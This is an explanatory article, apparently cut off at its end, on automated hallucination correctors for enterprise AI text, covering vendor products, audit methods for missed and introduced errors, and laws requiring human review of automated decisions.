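# Human oversight of automated hallucination correction in enterprise AI

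## What an automated corrector does and where people review its work

Automated hallucination correction is a safeguard for text from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. A second system compares the text with the documents it should be based on, then rewrites or deletes unsupported statements before anyone reads the result. Vendors sell these systems for customer-service chatbots, summaries of company documents and notes of medical appointments. The systems miss some errors and introduce others, so a company that uses one still has to decide which outputs a person will review, when, and how much of the automated editing the reviewer will see.

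### Unsupported and false

A hallucination is a statement in AI output that is false or that the supplied source documents do not support. Source documents are the texts a company checks the output against, such as a policy manual, a contract or a conversation transcript. A false statement is usually also unsupported, but *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes an exception. If a passage names the previous holder of an office and someone asks who holds it today, a model that copies the name gives an answer that is supported but false, while the current holder's name would be correct but unsupported.

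Commercial correctors mostly check whether source documents support an answer, so they are only as reliable as those documents. An example in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* documentation illustrates the risk, probably unintentionally. A customer asks for the current interest rate, and the draft answer is 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%," so the corrector changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." If the rate has since risen to 5%, the corrector has replaced a true statement with a false one. It has also dropped the date, which might have helped the customer see that the figure was old. Microsoft does advise customers to keep their sources recent. A corrector that relied on general knowledge could make the opposite mistake. Suleman Kazi of Vectara, which sells AI search and assistants, gave VentureBeat the example of a science-fiction novel with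 a red sky. Such a corrector would change the sky to blue and make an accurate summary wrong.

Most of these systems sit on top of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and a language model uses them to write its answer. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) point out in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this reduces invented content without eliminating it, and that readers cannot tell a grounded sentence from an invented one. The search can also fail. Redgate's *How to stop AI hallucinations in enterprise RAG systems* describes software that cuts documents into fixed-length pieces, so that "Refunds are allowed" lands in one piece and the exception for promotional tickets in another. If the search returns only the first piece, the model will answer that refunds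 are always allowed, and a corrector that sees only the same piece will find that answer fully supported.

### One answer from draft to release

Mulakkayala and colleagues at Leiden University built a corrector from openly available models and published what it did at each step. They used RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. One summary contained the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source mentioned the possible 15 years in prison but not the March 26 arrest date.

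First, a detector compared the whole answer with its source and flagged it as containing something unsupported. Answers without a flag went through unchanged. A program with fixed rules then split the answer into claims. Each claim should have contained one fact, but the arrest date and the prison term stayed together in one claim. The system then searched for evidence by matching the claim to source text that shared its distinctive words.

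The verdict came from the verifier, the component that judges whether the source documents support a claim. In this pipeline it was a language model that had to answer yes or no, and the software turned the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Claims that scored 0.50 or more stayed in the answer. The rest went to repair, including the arrest claim, which scored 0.00. The score ranks claims but is not calibrated, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that a claim has a 90% chance of being right.

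The corrector rewrites or deletes what the verifier rejects. The Leiden group compared three versions. Deletion removed the whole claim, including the true prison term as well as the invented date. Substitution replaced the claim with the nearest source text, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." The rewriting version produced "She could face 15 years in prison," which keeps the supported part of the claim and most of the original wording.

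The pipeline checked each replacement before accepting it. It tested for numbers, dates or names absent from the source, and the verifier then scored the edited text again. If a rewrite failed, the pipeline used a fragment of the source instead, and if that also failed, it deleted the claim. It then reassembled the answer for release.

The rewriting step depends heavily on its instructions. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) gives a typical set, which tells the model to correct a flagged claim if it contradicts the input, keep it if the input directly supports it, and remove it if nothing can verify it. The model must add no new facts and must leave unflagged claims alone, apart from small changes for coherence. It may keep flagged claims because verifiers raise false alarms, rejecting claims that are correct. A false alarm can lead to an introduced error, which is an error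 that the correction creates. Introduced errors and the errors that the verifier missed together make up the residual error in the text. False alarms also occurred in the Leiden pipeline, which edited most of the correct answers that its detector had flagged by mistake.

Researchers were correcting finished text in this way before the current products existed. An early method, RARR, retrieved outside evidence for each claim and made the smallest edit needed to match the claim to that evidence. It needed only the finished text, so it could correct output from models whose inner workings were closed. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in such methods. Some use the same model to write and to verify, which can reproduce the original mistake, and many rely on a single search channel.

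Some newer systems repeat the cycle. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) labels each claim true, false or unverified, rewrites the answer, and measures the share of supported claims again. It stops when that share reaches a set threshold or a round brings no improvement. Its evidence comes from outside sources such as Google Search, so the check is closer to a test of truth than a comparison with one supplied document would be. In the paper's illustration, correction raises the score from 0.42 to 0.93 but leaves one incorrect claim.

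### Flagging, blocking and rewriting

Many checking tools never change the text. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that returns a support score between 0 and 1 and cites the passages behind each claim. The service counts a partly supported claim as ungrounded. Slack's Slackbot assistant goes slightly further. When an answer links to a file that does not exist, the user sees a "Link not found" tag and Slack's advice to review the whole response carefully. Other systems withhold the answer or the offending passage.

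Microsoft argues for rewriting errors because blocking them often spoils the product. According to katelynrothney (2024), in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, customers who already had Microsoft's detection tool asked what they could do with a detected error besides block it, and cutting out passages can leave incoherent text. Huang's review adds that a local revision saves more useful work when the only fault in a good answer is one unsupported modifier. But a rewrite also removes the flag that would have shown a reviewer where to look, and the new text reads smoothly even where the corrector went wrong.

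### The products

Vectara launched its Hallucination Corrector as a technology preview on 13 May 2025 (Vectara, 2025), and its *Guardian Agents for Trusted and Scalable AI* page still offered it in 2026. A detection model scores the answer against the source documents. If the risk of hallucination passes a threshold, the corrector returns a minimally changed version with an explanation. It can also return an empty text if nothing in the draft was worth keeping. Vectara claims hallucination rates below 1% for small models (fewer than 7 billion parameters), and SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025) reports a rate of about 0.9% from the company's own initial testing.

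The worked example in Vectara's *Correct Hallucinations API Definition* shows why such numbers need a close reading. The draft states that the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1920 and negotiated mainly by France, Britain, Italy and Japan. The corrector changes the year to 1919 and replaces Japan with the United States, and the source supports both edits. But the corrected text still mentions France, Britain, Italy and the end of the war, none of which appear in the source. These remaining statements are broadly true, but they count as residual errors because the source does not support them.

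Microsoft announced its correction feature, part of the Azure AI Content Safety service, in September 2024, and in 2026 its documentation still labelled the feature a preview. When the feature detects a sentence that is not supported by the source, it sends a new request to a language model, which deletes the sentence if it is unrelated to the source and otherwise rewrites it. The service officially supports only English. Microsoft presents the feature partly as a way to reduce manual review time, but The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reported at launch that the company did not guarantee perfect results.

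Amazon's product checks answers but does not rewrite them. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS explains that a customer uploads a rulebook, for instance on parental leave, and the software turns it into formal logic. The service, generally available since August 2025, then tests whether an answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or holds only under conditions it doesn't mention. In *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, AWS tells developers to send a failed answer back to a language model with the rules it broke, test the new version, and stop after a set limit, typically two to five rounds. If the answer still fails, the application can return a default message or the best attempt with a warning, so a user may still receive an answer that never passed.

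AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees", but these cover only the statements that the software translated into the rulebook's terms. In AWS's own example, an answer that says a student may hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note can pass if the rules have no variable for fake notes. The checks also ignore any retrieved documents that the developer supplies as grounding. With some ways of calling the service, a request without the right tags skips the check and returns no error, so whoever oversees the system should confirm from the usage count that the check ran.

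### What the reader sees of an edit

Vectara suggests several ways to present a correction. An application can replace the text silently, or show the corrected version with the changes highlighted and an explanation on request. It can also display the full explanation beside the correction, which Vectara recommends for testing and expert analysis. Another option is to leave the original in place, flag the doubtful parts, and offer the corrected version as an alternative. A separate setting rewords answers that are misleading but not hallucinated, which goes beyond checking whether the sources support an answer and into editing it.

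How a corrector presents its edits determines what happens when nobody reviews them. With silent replacement, the machine's version always takes effect, and the reader has no reason to suspect an edit. Microsoft's feature works this way by design, correcting the first draft before the user can see it. A highlighted edit also takes effect by default, but a reader can question it. A suggestion takes effect only if someone accepts it, so ignoring it keeps out any error the corrector introduced but leaves the original hallucination in place. Suggestions therefore suit a professional finishing a document better than a customer in a chat window, who usually has no source to check them against.

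### Abridge: correction followed by a signature

Abridge makes software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the clinical note. More than 150 health systems used its platform by August 2025, according to HLTH's *Abridge Outlines Approach to Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Clinical Notes* (2025). Abridge's white paper *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* explains how the company combines automatic correction with approval by a person.

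A language model writes a first draft from the transcript and the patient's record. A second model, trained on more than 50,000 examples, assesses how well the evidence supports each claim and writes an explanation. A correction system then fixes the flagged claim, deletes it, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In one example, the patient says he takes Prozac, then corrects himself to Lexapro. The draft lists Prozac, and the corrector changes it to Lexapro.

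Abridge grades support on five levels: direct support, reasonable inference, questionable inference, "unmentioned" and contradiction. If a doctor and patient discuss metformin and blood-sugar tests, it is a reasonable inference to mention diabetes in the note, even if neither of them said the word. A corrector that required literal support would delete that mention. Abridge rates severity separately, because a slightly wrong dose may matter far more than an invented remark that doesn't affect anyone's care.

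The clinician who saw the patient then reviews the note, with links to the evidence behind it, and edits it if necessary before it enters the health record. This reviewer (a person who can change, reject or release an output) was in the room and knows things that the transcript doesn't contain, including their own unspoken judgements. Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on its own internal benchmark, against 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These figures measure only detection, not how often the corrections were right or how many of the remaining errors clinicians noticed.

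### Where a person can stand

A company can place its reviewers at four points, and it can use more than one.

At Abridge, a person approves every output. Only this kind of review gives someone the chance to stop any error before it does harm, including a false statement that matches the source documents. Its effectiveness depends on the reviewers' catch rate, the share of errors in the reviewed outputs that they find. It also takes reading time for every item, which makes it too slow for a chatbot that must answer within seconds.

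Requiring approval only for selected outputs saves most of that time. Microsoft (2026) describes confidence scores that help determine which results go straight through and which go to a person. Vectara's examples include flagging high-risk maintenance actions for human review. The reviewer can stop errors only in the outputs selected for review, so an error scored as safe goes out without anyone reading it.

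In a post-release audit, someone checks a sample of released outputs. The audit comes too late for the first reader of a bad answer, although the company can still issue a correction. It is useful for finding recurring faults and estimating the escape rate, the share of released outputs that contain an error after every check. Detecting rare errors requires large samples. If one output in a thousand is wrong, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including a wrong output.

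Handling complaints takes the least effort to set up. In Slack, for example, users can report a bad answer with a thumbs-down button if their workspace has enabled feedback. Complaints can also expose errors in the source documents, because a customer may know facts that the company's files get wrong. But readers have to recognise a mistake before they can report it, and a fluent answer gives them little reason to suspect one. Redgate describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, when the policy required him to claim it at booking. He discovered the error when the airline refused his refund, and he sued and won.

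## Measuring the errors that correction misses or introduces

A company should audit a corrector on its own documents before relying on it. The usual automatic score is the share of claims that the verifier accepts after correction, so it counts every error the verifier missed as a success. To find those errors, people have to check the corrected text against the sources, and sometimes against facts the sources don't contain.

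### Five kinds of residual error

| Residual error | How it arises | How an auditor can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The verifier accepts a false or unsupported claim in the draft | An expert checks a sample of accepted claims |
| Introduced | The corrector turns a correct claim into a wrong one or adds a new error | Someone compares each edit with the draft and the source |
| Weakened | The corrector makes a claim vaguer or narrower until the verifier accepts it | The same comparison, with a separate label for lost meaning |
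| Faithful to a bad source | The text follows a source document that is wrong or out of date | An expert checks the claim against current facts |
| Omitted | The draft or the correction leaves out something the reader needs | An expert reads the source first and lists what the answer should contain |

Weakened claims are the hardest to judge. If a draft wrongly states that a guideline recommends a drug, changing this to "the drug may be an option for some patients" is a partial repair. If the guideline does recommend the drug, the same edit removes useful information, although the new sentence is not strictly false. Omissions are also difficult, because a verifier checks an answer claim by claim and has nothing to check when the answer leaves out an exception.

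An audit should count each kind of error separately, because the total can fall even when a corrector introduces new errors. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to correct automatic speech transcripts. In one test on Chinese recordings, the overall character error rate fell from 5.06% to 4.32%, but the rate of missing characters rose from 0.29% to 0.44% and that of extra characters from 0.12% to 0.21%. Huang recommends counting corrections separately from regressions (claims that were right before the edit and wrong after it), and checking whether the supported content of the original answer survived.

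The simplest test for introduced errors is to give the corrector text that needs no correction. *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese professional writing, includes error-free passages and counts the edits each system makes to them per 100 characters, which should be zero. One model, CEC3-4B, made 0.34, about the same as the 0.33 that the benchmark's passages with factual errors needed. A company can run this test with old answers that its experts have already approved. Some edits will be harmless rewording, so someone has to read them as well as count them.

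### Edits that match the wrong facts

In Microsoft's interest-rate example, the corrector replaced the draft's 5% with the source's 4.5% and dropped the source's date, July 2024. That edit would still pass an automatic check.

If a verifier checks the new answer, it will find 4.5% in the source and accept it. An auditor who has only the source may do the same. But whether the edit corrected the answer depends on today's rate, which the source doesn't give. If the rate is now 4%, the customer has received one wrong figure in place of another. "As of July 2024, the interest rate was 4.5%" would have been accurate whatever the rate is today.

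In another Microsoft example, a medical summary calls the patient Kevin, the source calls her Jane, and the corrector changes Kevin to Jane. This is a good edit if the software supplied the right record. If it supplied another patient's record, the edit puts Jane's name on Kevin's summary and removes the mismatch that might have alerted a clinician.

Checking answers against the supplied documents will not reveal that a document is outdated or that the software retrieved the wrong one. For at least part of the sample, the auditor should also check for these problems and look up the facts independently.

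### An audit of 606 rejected claims

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited a corrector in enough detail that a company could model its own test on theirs. They wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. One hundred questions described a patient from a published case report and asked how the guideline applied, and the other 60 asked for facts such as thresholds. A practising internist approved every question.

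GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory, without seeing the guidelines, so that hallucinations would occur naturally. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and much cheaper model, split the answer into claims, compared each one with five passages from the guidelines, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the new answer, for up to three rounds. Unverifiable claims stayed in the text. These included every statement the system classed as about the individual patient, because a general guideline cannot confirm those.

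The researchers tried four ways of finding the passages. The first searched 525 large passages, and the second searched 1,035 smaller ones, with many tables split into single recommendations or rows. The third searched the smaller passages from the relevant guideline only, and the fourth narrowed the search to the relevant sections. The researchers ran each set-up three times on every question, which produced 1,920 final answers.

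The team then manually reviewed all 606 claims that the verifier had refuted on its first pass. They found that 284 contradicted the guideline, 235 were false alarms, 50 agreed with another medical source and did not directly contradict the guideline, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. The share of rejections that were true hallucinations ranged from 44.7% with the large passages to 50.6% with the section filter. The filter used labels showing which guideline sections each question came from, and many real systems would not have these labels.

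Whether the other rejections were mistakes depends partly on what a company wants to remove. If every answer must follow the current guideline, rejecting the 37 claims from other versions was right, and the share of justified rejections across all four set-ups rises from 47% to 53%. If the company also wants to exclude true statements that its own documents do not support, rejecting the 50 claims from other sources was right too, and the share rises to 61%.

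The audit labels are also less certain for false alarms than for hallucinations. The internist reviewed the claims that the team had provisionally labelled as true hallucinations and reclassified a few, but the paper describes no similar review of the false alarms. When GPT-5.4 acted as a second verifier, it agreed with the original verifier on 113 of the 235 claims that the audit called false alarms. Some of these claims may be wrong, and if all 113 were, true hallucinations would make up about 66% of the rejections. Two models from the same developer may also share the same mistakes, in which case a company cannot rely on a second model to audit the first.

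### What happened to the rejected claims

Many of the 606 rejections concerned the same claim in another set-up or run. Masimov and colleagues grouped these repeats into 160 distinct claims, a number that matches the number of questions only by coincidence. True hallucinations made up 37% of the distinct claims, a smaller share than of the 606 rejections, because the verifier tended to reject real errors in more of the set-ups. The table shows how the claims ended up after correction.

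| Audit label | Distinct claims | Ended correct | Weakened | Made wrong | Kept unchanged | Still rejected | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 59 | 38 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| False alarm | 75 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct by another source | 18 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Other guideline version | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The corrector handled real hallucinations fairly well, correcting 38 of 59. False alarms caused most of the damage. In 15 of 75 cases, the corrector turned a correct claim into an error. It had been told to fix a sentence that was already correct, so any substantial change was likely to make the sentence worse. The corrector also often weakened claims, and 28 of the 36 it weakened had been correct or medically defensible before the edit.

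A better verifier would prevent some of this damage. The researchers found 44 cases in which correction had made a claim wrong. GPT-5.4, the stronger second verifier, would not have rejected the original claim in 45.5% of them, but it would not have approved it in the rest either.

### What the 1.7% leaves out

A blind audit by Masimov and colleagues suggests that two of their conclusions are far too favourable: that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, and that correction reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold.

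The 1.7% is 32 answers out of 1,920. It includes only answers with a claim that the verifier was still rejecting when correction stopped. The audit found that 27 of the 76 rejected claims were correct and 49 were errors. Of these errors, 26 were hallucinations that the system had failed to fix, 17 came from the correction, 3 followed another guideline version, and 3 were other new errors. These are the easiest errors for a company to stop, because the system has already flagged them and can withhold the answer.

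To look for errors that the verifier had accepted, the researchers ran a blind audit, an expert check made without seeing what the machine had decided. They started with 300 claims that the verifier had labelled supported on its first pass. The second verifier disputed 11 of these. The internist reviewed all 11 and found 3 wrong, then reviewed 89 of the other 289 and found 2 wrong. Each group has to count in proportion to its size:

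$$\frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89}+\frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11}\approx 3.2\%$$

Because the error rate was much higher among the disputed claims, disagreement between verifiers can help select outputs for review. The sample contained only five errors, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. All five were small deviations from the guideline. For example, two answers gave the threshold for a fast atrial rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A clinician would probably need to check the guideline to notice the difference.

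An error rate of 3.2% across the 14,274 claims that the verifier accepted on its first pass comes to about 450 wrong claims, or roughly one for every four answers. The headline figure, by contrast, implies one faulty answer in sixty.

The verifier rejected 284 wrong claims and accepted about 450, so it found about 39% of them. As a rough estimate from the same numbers, if the missed claims stayed in the text, correction reduced the total from about 735 wrong claims to about 500, or by roughly a third. The reduction would be 62% or 19% at the two ends of the blind audit's interval. The claimed factor of ten comes from comparing 284 wrong *claims* before correction with 32 faulty *answers* after it. Even among the errors that the verifier flagged, the number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, a factor of less than six.

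The paper also reports that correction introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors in final answers, or 35%. This figure has the same limitation, because it excludes the roughly 450 errors that the verifier accepted. Including them lowers the share to about 3%. The true share could be higher, because the blind audit covered only first-pass claims and so could not find errors that correction introduced and the verifier then accepted.

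My estimates for the whole set of answers inherit several weaknesses from the study.

The same claim could be counted up to four times in the total of 14,274, once for each set-up, which inflates the number of wrong claims but not the rate per answer. The total also appears to include claims that the verifier labelled unverifiable, while the internist's sample came only from those labelled supported. The hand audit measured agreement with the guidelines, whereas the blind audit measured clinical correctness. A single clinician, who co-wrote the paper, did all the expert review.

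The error rates will not carry over to other systems. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, much weaker than the best models of 2026, and a better verifier would probably miss fewer errors. Drafts written from memory also contain different mistakes from drafts written with access to the source documents.

Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times, because a single run flagged only 36% to 41% of the confirmed hallucinations, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. But each run seems to have started with a new draft, so a run may have failed to flag a hallucination only because its draft didn't contain it. A company could test whether repeated checks help by repeating them on the same draft.

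### Why "below 1%" depends on the detector

Vectara claimed hallucination rates below 1% in a press release, but did not identify there the test documents or the method for counting the remaining hallucinations. The choice of documents and the counting method can both change the result a great deal.

Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* reports tests of an early corrector, whose results the company measured with its own detector, HHEM. An automatic count leaves out any hallucination the detector misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a hallucination, a detector finds 80 of them, and a corrector repairs all 80 perfectly. A company that measures the results with the same detector will report a hallucination rate of zero, although 20 answers are still wrong. If the detector had found only 50, the company would still report zero, with 50 answers wrong.

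A different detector gives a fairer test, but it makes mistakes of its own. If $h$ is the true share of texts with a hallucination, $s$ the share of those that the detector finds, and $f$ the share of faithful texts that it flags by mistake, the measured rate is:

$$m = hs + (1-h)f$$

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic values for $s$ and $f$. The paper's best judge, a language model given human-labelled summaries of the same article, caught 322 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones (13%). With that false-alarm rate, even a perfect set of summaries would have a measured hallucination rate of 13%. The test articles were unusually hard, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary text. Still, a measured rate below 1% requires a detector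 that almost never raises a false alarm on the test documents, and such a detector may also miss many hallucinations. With no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.9% means a true rate of 1.1% if the detector finds 81% of hallucinations, and 1.8% if it finds half.

Vectara's *HCMBench*, an open-source kit for testing correctors, improves on a single detector by supporting several and by including a dummy corrector that makes no edits, as a baseline. Vectara tested its own product by majority vote among the specialised models HHEM and Bespoke-MiniCheck and the general-purpose model Llama 3.3.

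Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, had tested the same three on four datasets with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated texts that a detector flags and the share of faithful texts that it passes. Guessing scores 50%. The open version of HHEM averaged 67.1%, MiniCheck 71.2% and Llama 3.3 74.4%. No standard detector in the study averaged above 78%. Most detectors scored close to 50% on *FaithBench*, a set of difficult summaries, although its creators had chosen cases on which detectors disagreed. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better, but a vendor would need human-labelled data to show it.

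Measured hallucination rates also depend on the test documents. When Vectara replaced the roughly 1,000 articles in its public ranking of language models with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, the rates rose sharply. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both exceeded 10%, and the best model had a rate of 3.3%. Those figures describe uncorrected summaries, but a corrector's results will also depend on how closely the test resembles the buyer's documents. A buyer should ask the vendor for the detector and the test set, then have people label a sample from its own files.

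### Why similar text can still be wrong

Vectara published several failures of its early corrector. In one, the source lists the director, writer and cast of the film *Easy A* but contains nothing about the plot. The draft summary describes a student, Emma Stone, who uses an online dating website to find a new love interest after her boyfriend leaves her. The corrector removed the break-up but kept the dating website. In another, the source names only the producers and distributor of *Soul Food*, but the draft describes a dinner in memory of a dead friend. The corrected version still has three friends reuniting at a dinner to celebrate a friend's life.

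Almost everything in both drafts was unsupported, so the corrector should have deleted nearly all of it. Vectara explains that it had designed the model to make small edits rather than remove large pieces of text. That model is no longer current, but the Treaty of Versailles example in the documentation for Vectara's later product also leaves unsupported details in place.

Vectara checked for unnecessary edits with two measures of similarity between the draft and the corrected text. ROUGE measures overlap in wording, and BERTScore estimates similarity in meaning. A high score shows that the corrector changed little, which is good when the draft was mostly right. It doesn't show whether the changes were correct or whether the corrector should have changed more.

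A single wrong word can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its similarity score. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* tested a corrector on 57 false news summaries, each made by slightly altering a true one. Before correction, the false summaries already scored 93 out of 100 for similarity to the true versions. Correction raised this to 94, while a separate measure of contradiction fell only from 72 to 69, so most of the errors evidently remained. When the researchers replaced the model that ran the process, the new model edited none of the 100 summaries in the full test, yet the average similarity was 94 with either model.

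Similarity between the original and corrected text is useful only as a warning that a corrector may be rewriting too much. An auditor still has to read the edits, and comparing the corrector's results with those for the unedited text will show whether the edits achieved anything.

### Errors of omission

Auditors can measure missed errors directly by planting known errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. He gave the papers to AI reviewers, including general-purpose models and two commercial tools. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

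In one paper, Litvak removed the study's preregistration details (a public plan filed before the research begins) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers selected favourable results. A careful reviewer might have asked about them, but no system flagged their absence.

Seven errors are too few to establish how often AI systems miss omissions. A language model also decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. He did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how many of GPT-5.5's 512 comments on the ten papers were valid.

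The AI reviewers had only the altered papers, whereas a corrector also has the source documents and could in principle notice what is missing. But having both texts may not be enough. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which language models were bad at identifying what had been removed from a document, even when given both the original and the shortened copy. A corrector that checks one claim at a time doesn't make this comparison.

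A company can test whether a corrector catches omissions by deleting from approved answers a date, condition or exception that appears in the source. If a refund policy excludes promotional tickets, for example, the altered answer would say only that customers can get refunds. A corrector that leaves this answer unchanged fails the test, even if its verifier scores the answer as fully supported. To find omissions that occur naturally, an expert should read the question and the source before seeing the answer, write down what the customer needs to know, and then check the corrected text for each item.

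## Where law or professional duty requires a person to decide

Some laws and professional rules require a person to make certain decisions about individuals, however well a corrector scores in such tests. Other rules hold a person or a company answerable for a text but mostly don't specify how to check it. For much ordinary business text, no rule requires human review.

| Rule | Is automated correction enough on its own? | What a person must do | Applies from |
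|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU data protection law) | No, unless an exception allows an automated decision | Make decisions that seriously affect an individual | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Often, if the company provides safeguards | Step in when the individual asks | 5 February 2026 |
| California SB 947 (discipline and dismissal) | No | Corroborate a decision that relies mainly on an AI output | 1 July 2027 |
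| EU AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (high-risk systems) | No | Oversee the system, with power to override it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act Article 50(4) (published text) | Yes, if the company labels the text as AI-generated | Review the substance, if the company wants to omit the label | 2 August 2026 |
| Court filings (US and England) | No | Check citations and arguments before filing | Already in force |
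| Clinical notes (US hospitals) | No | Sign the note | Already in force |

### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Common examples are refusing a loan and rejecting a job application. A company may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

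A corrector doesn't normally decide anything, but it can change the text a decision is based on. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise a loan application and recommend an answer. A corrector checks the summary against the applicant's file, and a loan officer then approves or refuses the loan. The correction may make the summary more accurate, but it adds no human involvement because it is automated. Whether the loan decision counts as solely automated depends on what the officer does.

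The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a person was to repay, and a lender refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't rely on having a person at the end of the process if that person nearly always follows the machine. The judgment concerned a numerical score, and how it applies to written summaries is less clear. A summary that recommends refusal resembles the score more closely than one that only lists the applicant's income and debts.

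The UK has since moved away from the EU rule. Erskine-Fox (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that new Articles 22A–22D replaced Article 22 in February 2026, turning a general prohibition with narrow exceptions into a more permissive system with safeguards. A UK company can now let software make many serious decisions, but it must tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. The company may not need a reviewer for every decision, but it needs someone who can properly reconsider one when a customer objects.

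California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers a narrower set of decisions. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, forbids employers to rely *solely* on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. They may still rely *primarily* on one if a person corroborates the decision, so the headline of Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* overstates the ban. Employers can't use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They must also tell the employee in writing that they relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

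The law applies to systems that produce "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". An AI summary of an employee's record that recommends dismissal probably meets this definition, but it is less clear whether a plain summary does. The law also doesn't define "primarily". Employers have reason to be cautious about both points, because once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

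SB 947 lets the human corroborate the output with the same data that the system used, which is a weakness when checking corrected text. If that data contains another employee's warning letter, the summary will match the file and the reviewer will find no discrepancy. The law also accepts other evidence, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. An employer that wants to catch a faulty source would need to use some of it.

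National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments. SB 947 does not cover these decisions, so if a California employer uses corrected AI summaries to choose whom to interview, any duty to have a person decide would come from other laws.

### When a review is only nominal

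In 2019, when Article 22 still applied in the UK, the country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote that a decision remains solely automated if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it, and that the test is the degree and quality of the review before the final decision. UK law now uses the same idea to define a solely automated decision. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft published for consultation on 31 March, describes such a decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

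Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer must become involved while the outcome can still change and have suitable training and the power to alter it, according to a law firm's summary, *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Another law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), adds that the reviewer must understand the system's logic and limits, and that designing or building the system does not count as involvement in its decisions.

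In the loan example, the engineer who set the verifier's threshold is not a reviewer. Neither is the auditor who samples last month's refusals, because those applicants already have their answer. The loan officer can qualify only if he can reject the recommendation and knows what the corrector checked. If he believes "corrected" means "true", he may not look for an outdated income figure that the summary copied accurately from the file.

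The officer also needs the file itself and enough time to read it. European data protection authorities expect a person who reconsiders an automated decision to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything new that the affected person provides. An officer who clears 60 applications an hour has one minute for each, which is barely enough to read the summary. A company that sets such a target makes the review a formality, even if its written policy gives the officer full authority.

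A review is more likely to be genuine if reviewers find planted errors and sometimes reverse a recommendation for reasons they can explain. The rate at which they change drafts is weaker evidence, because a reviewer may change little when the drafts are good, or rephrase many sentences without opening a source document.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

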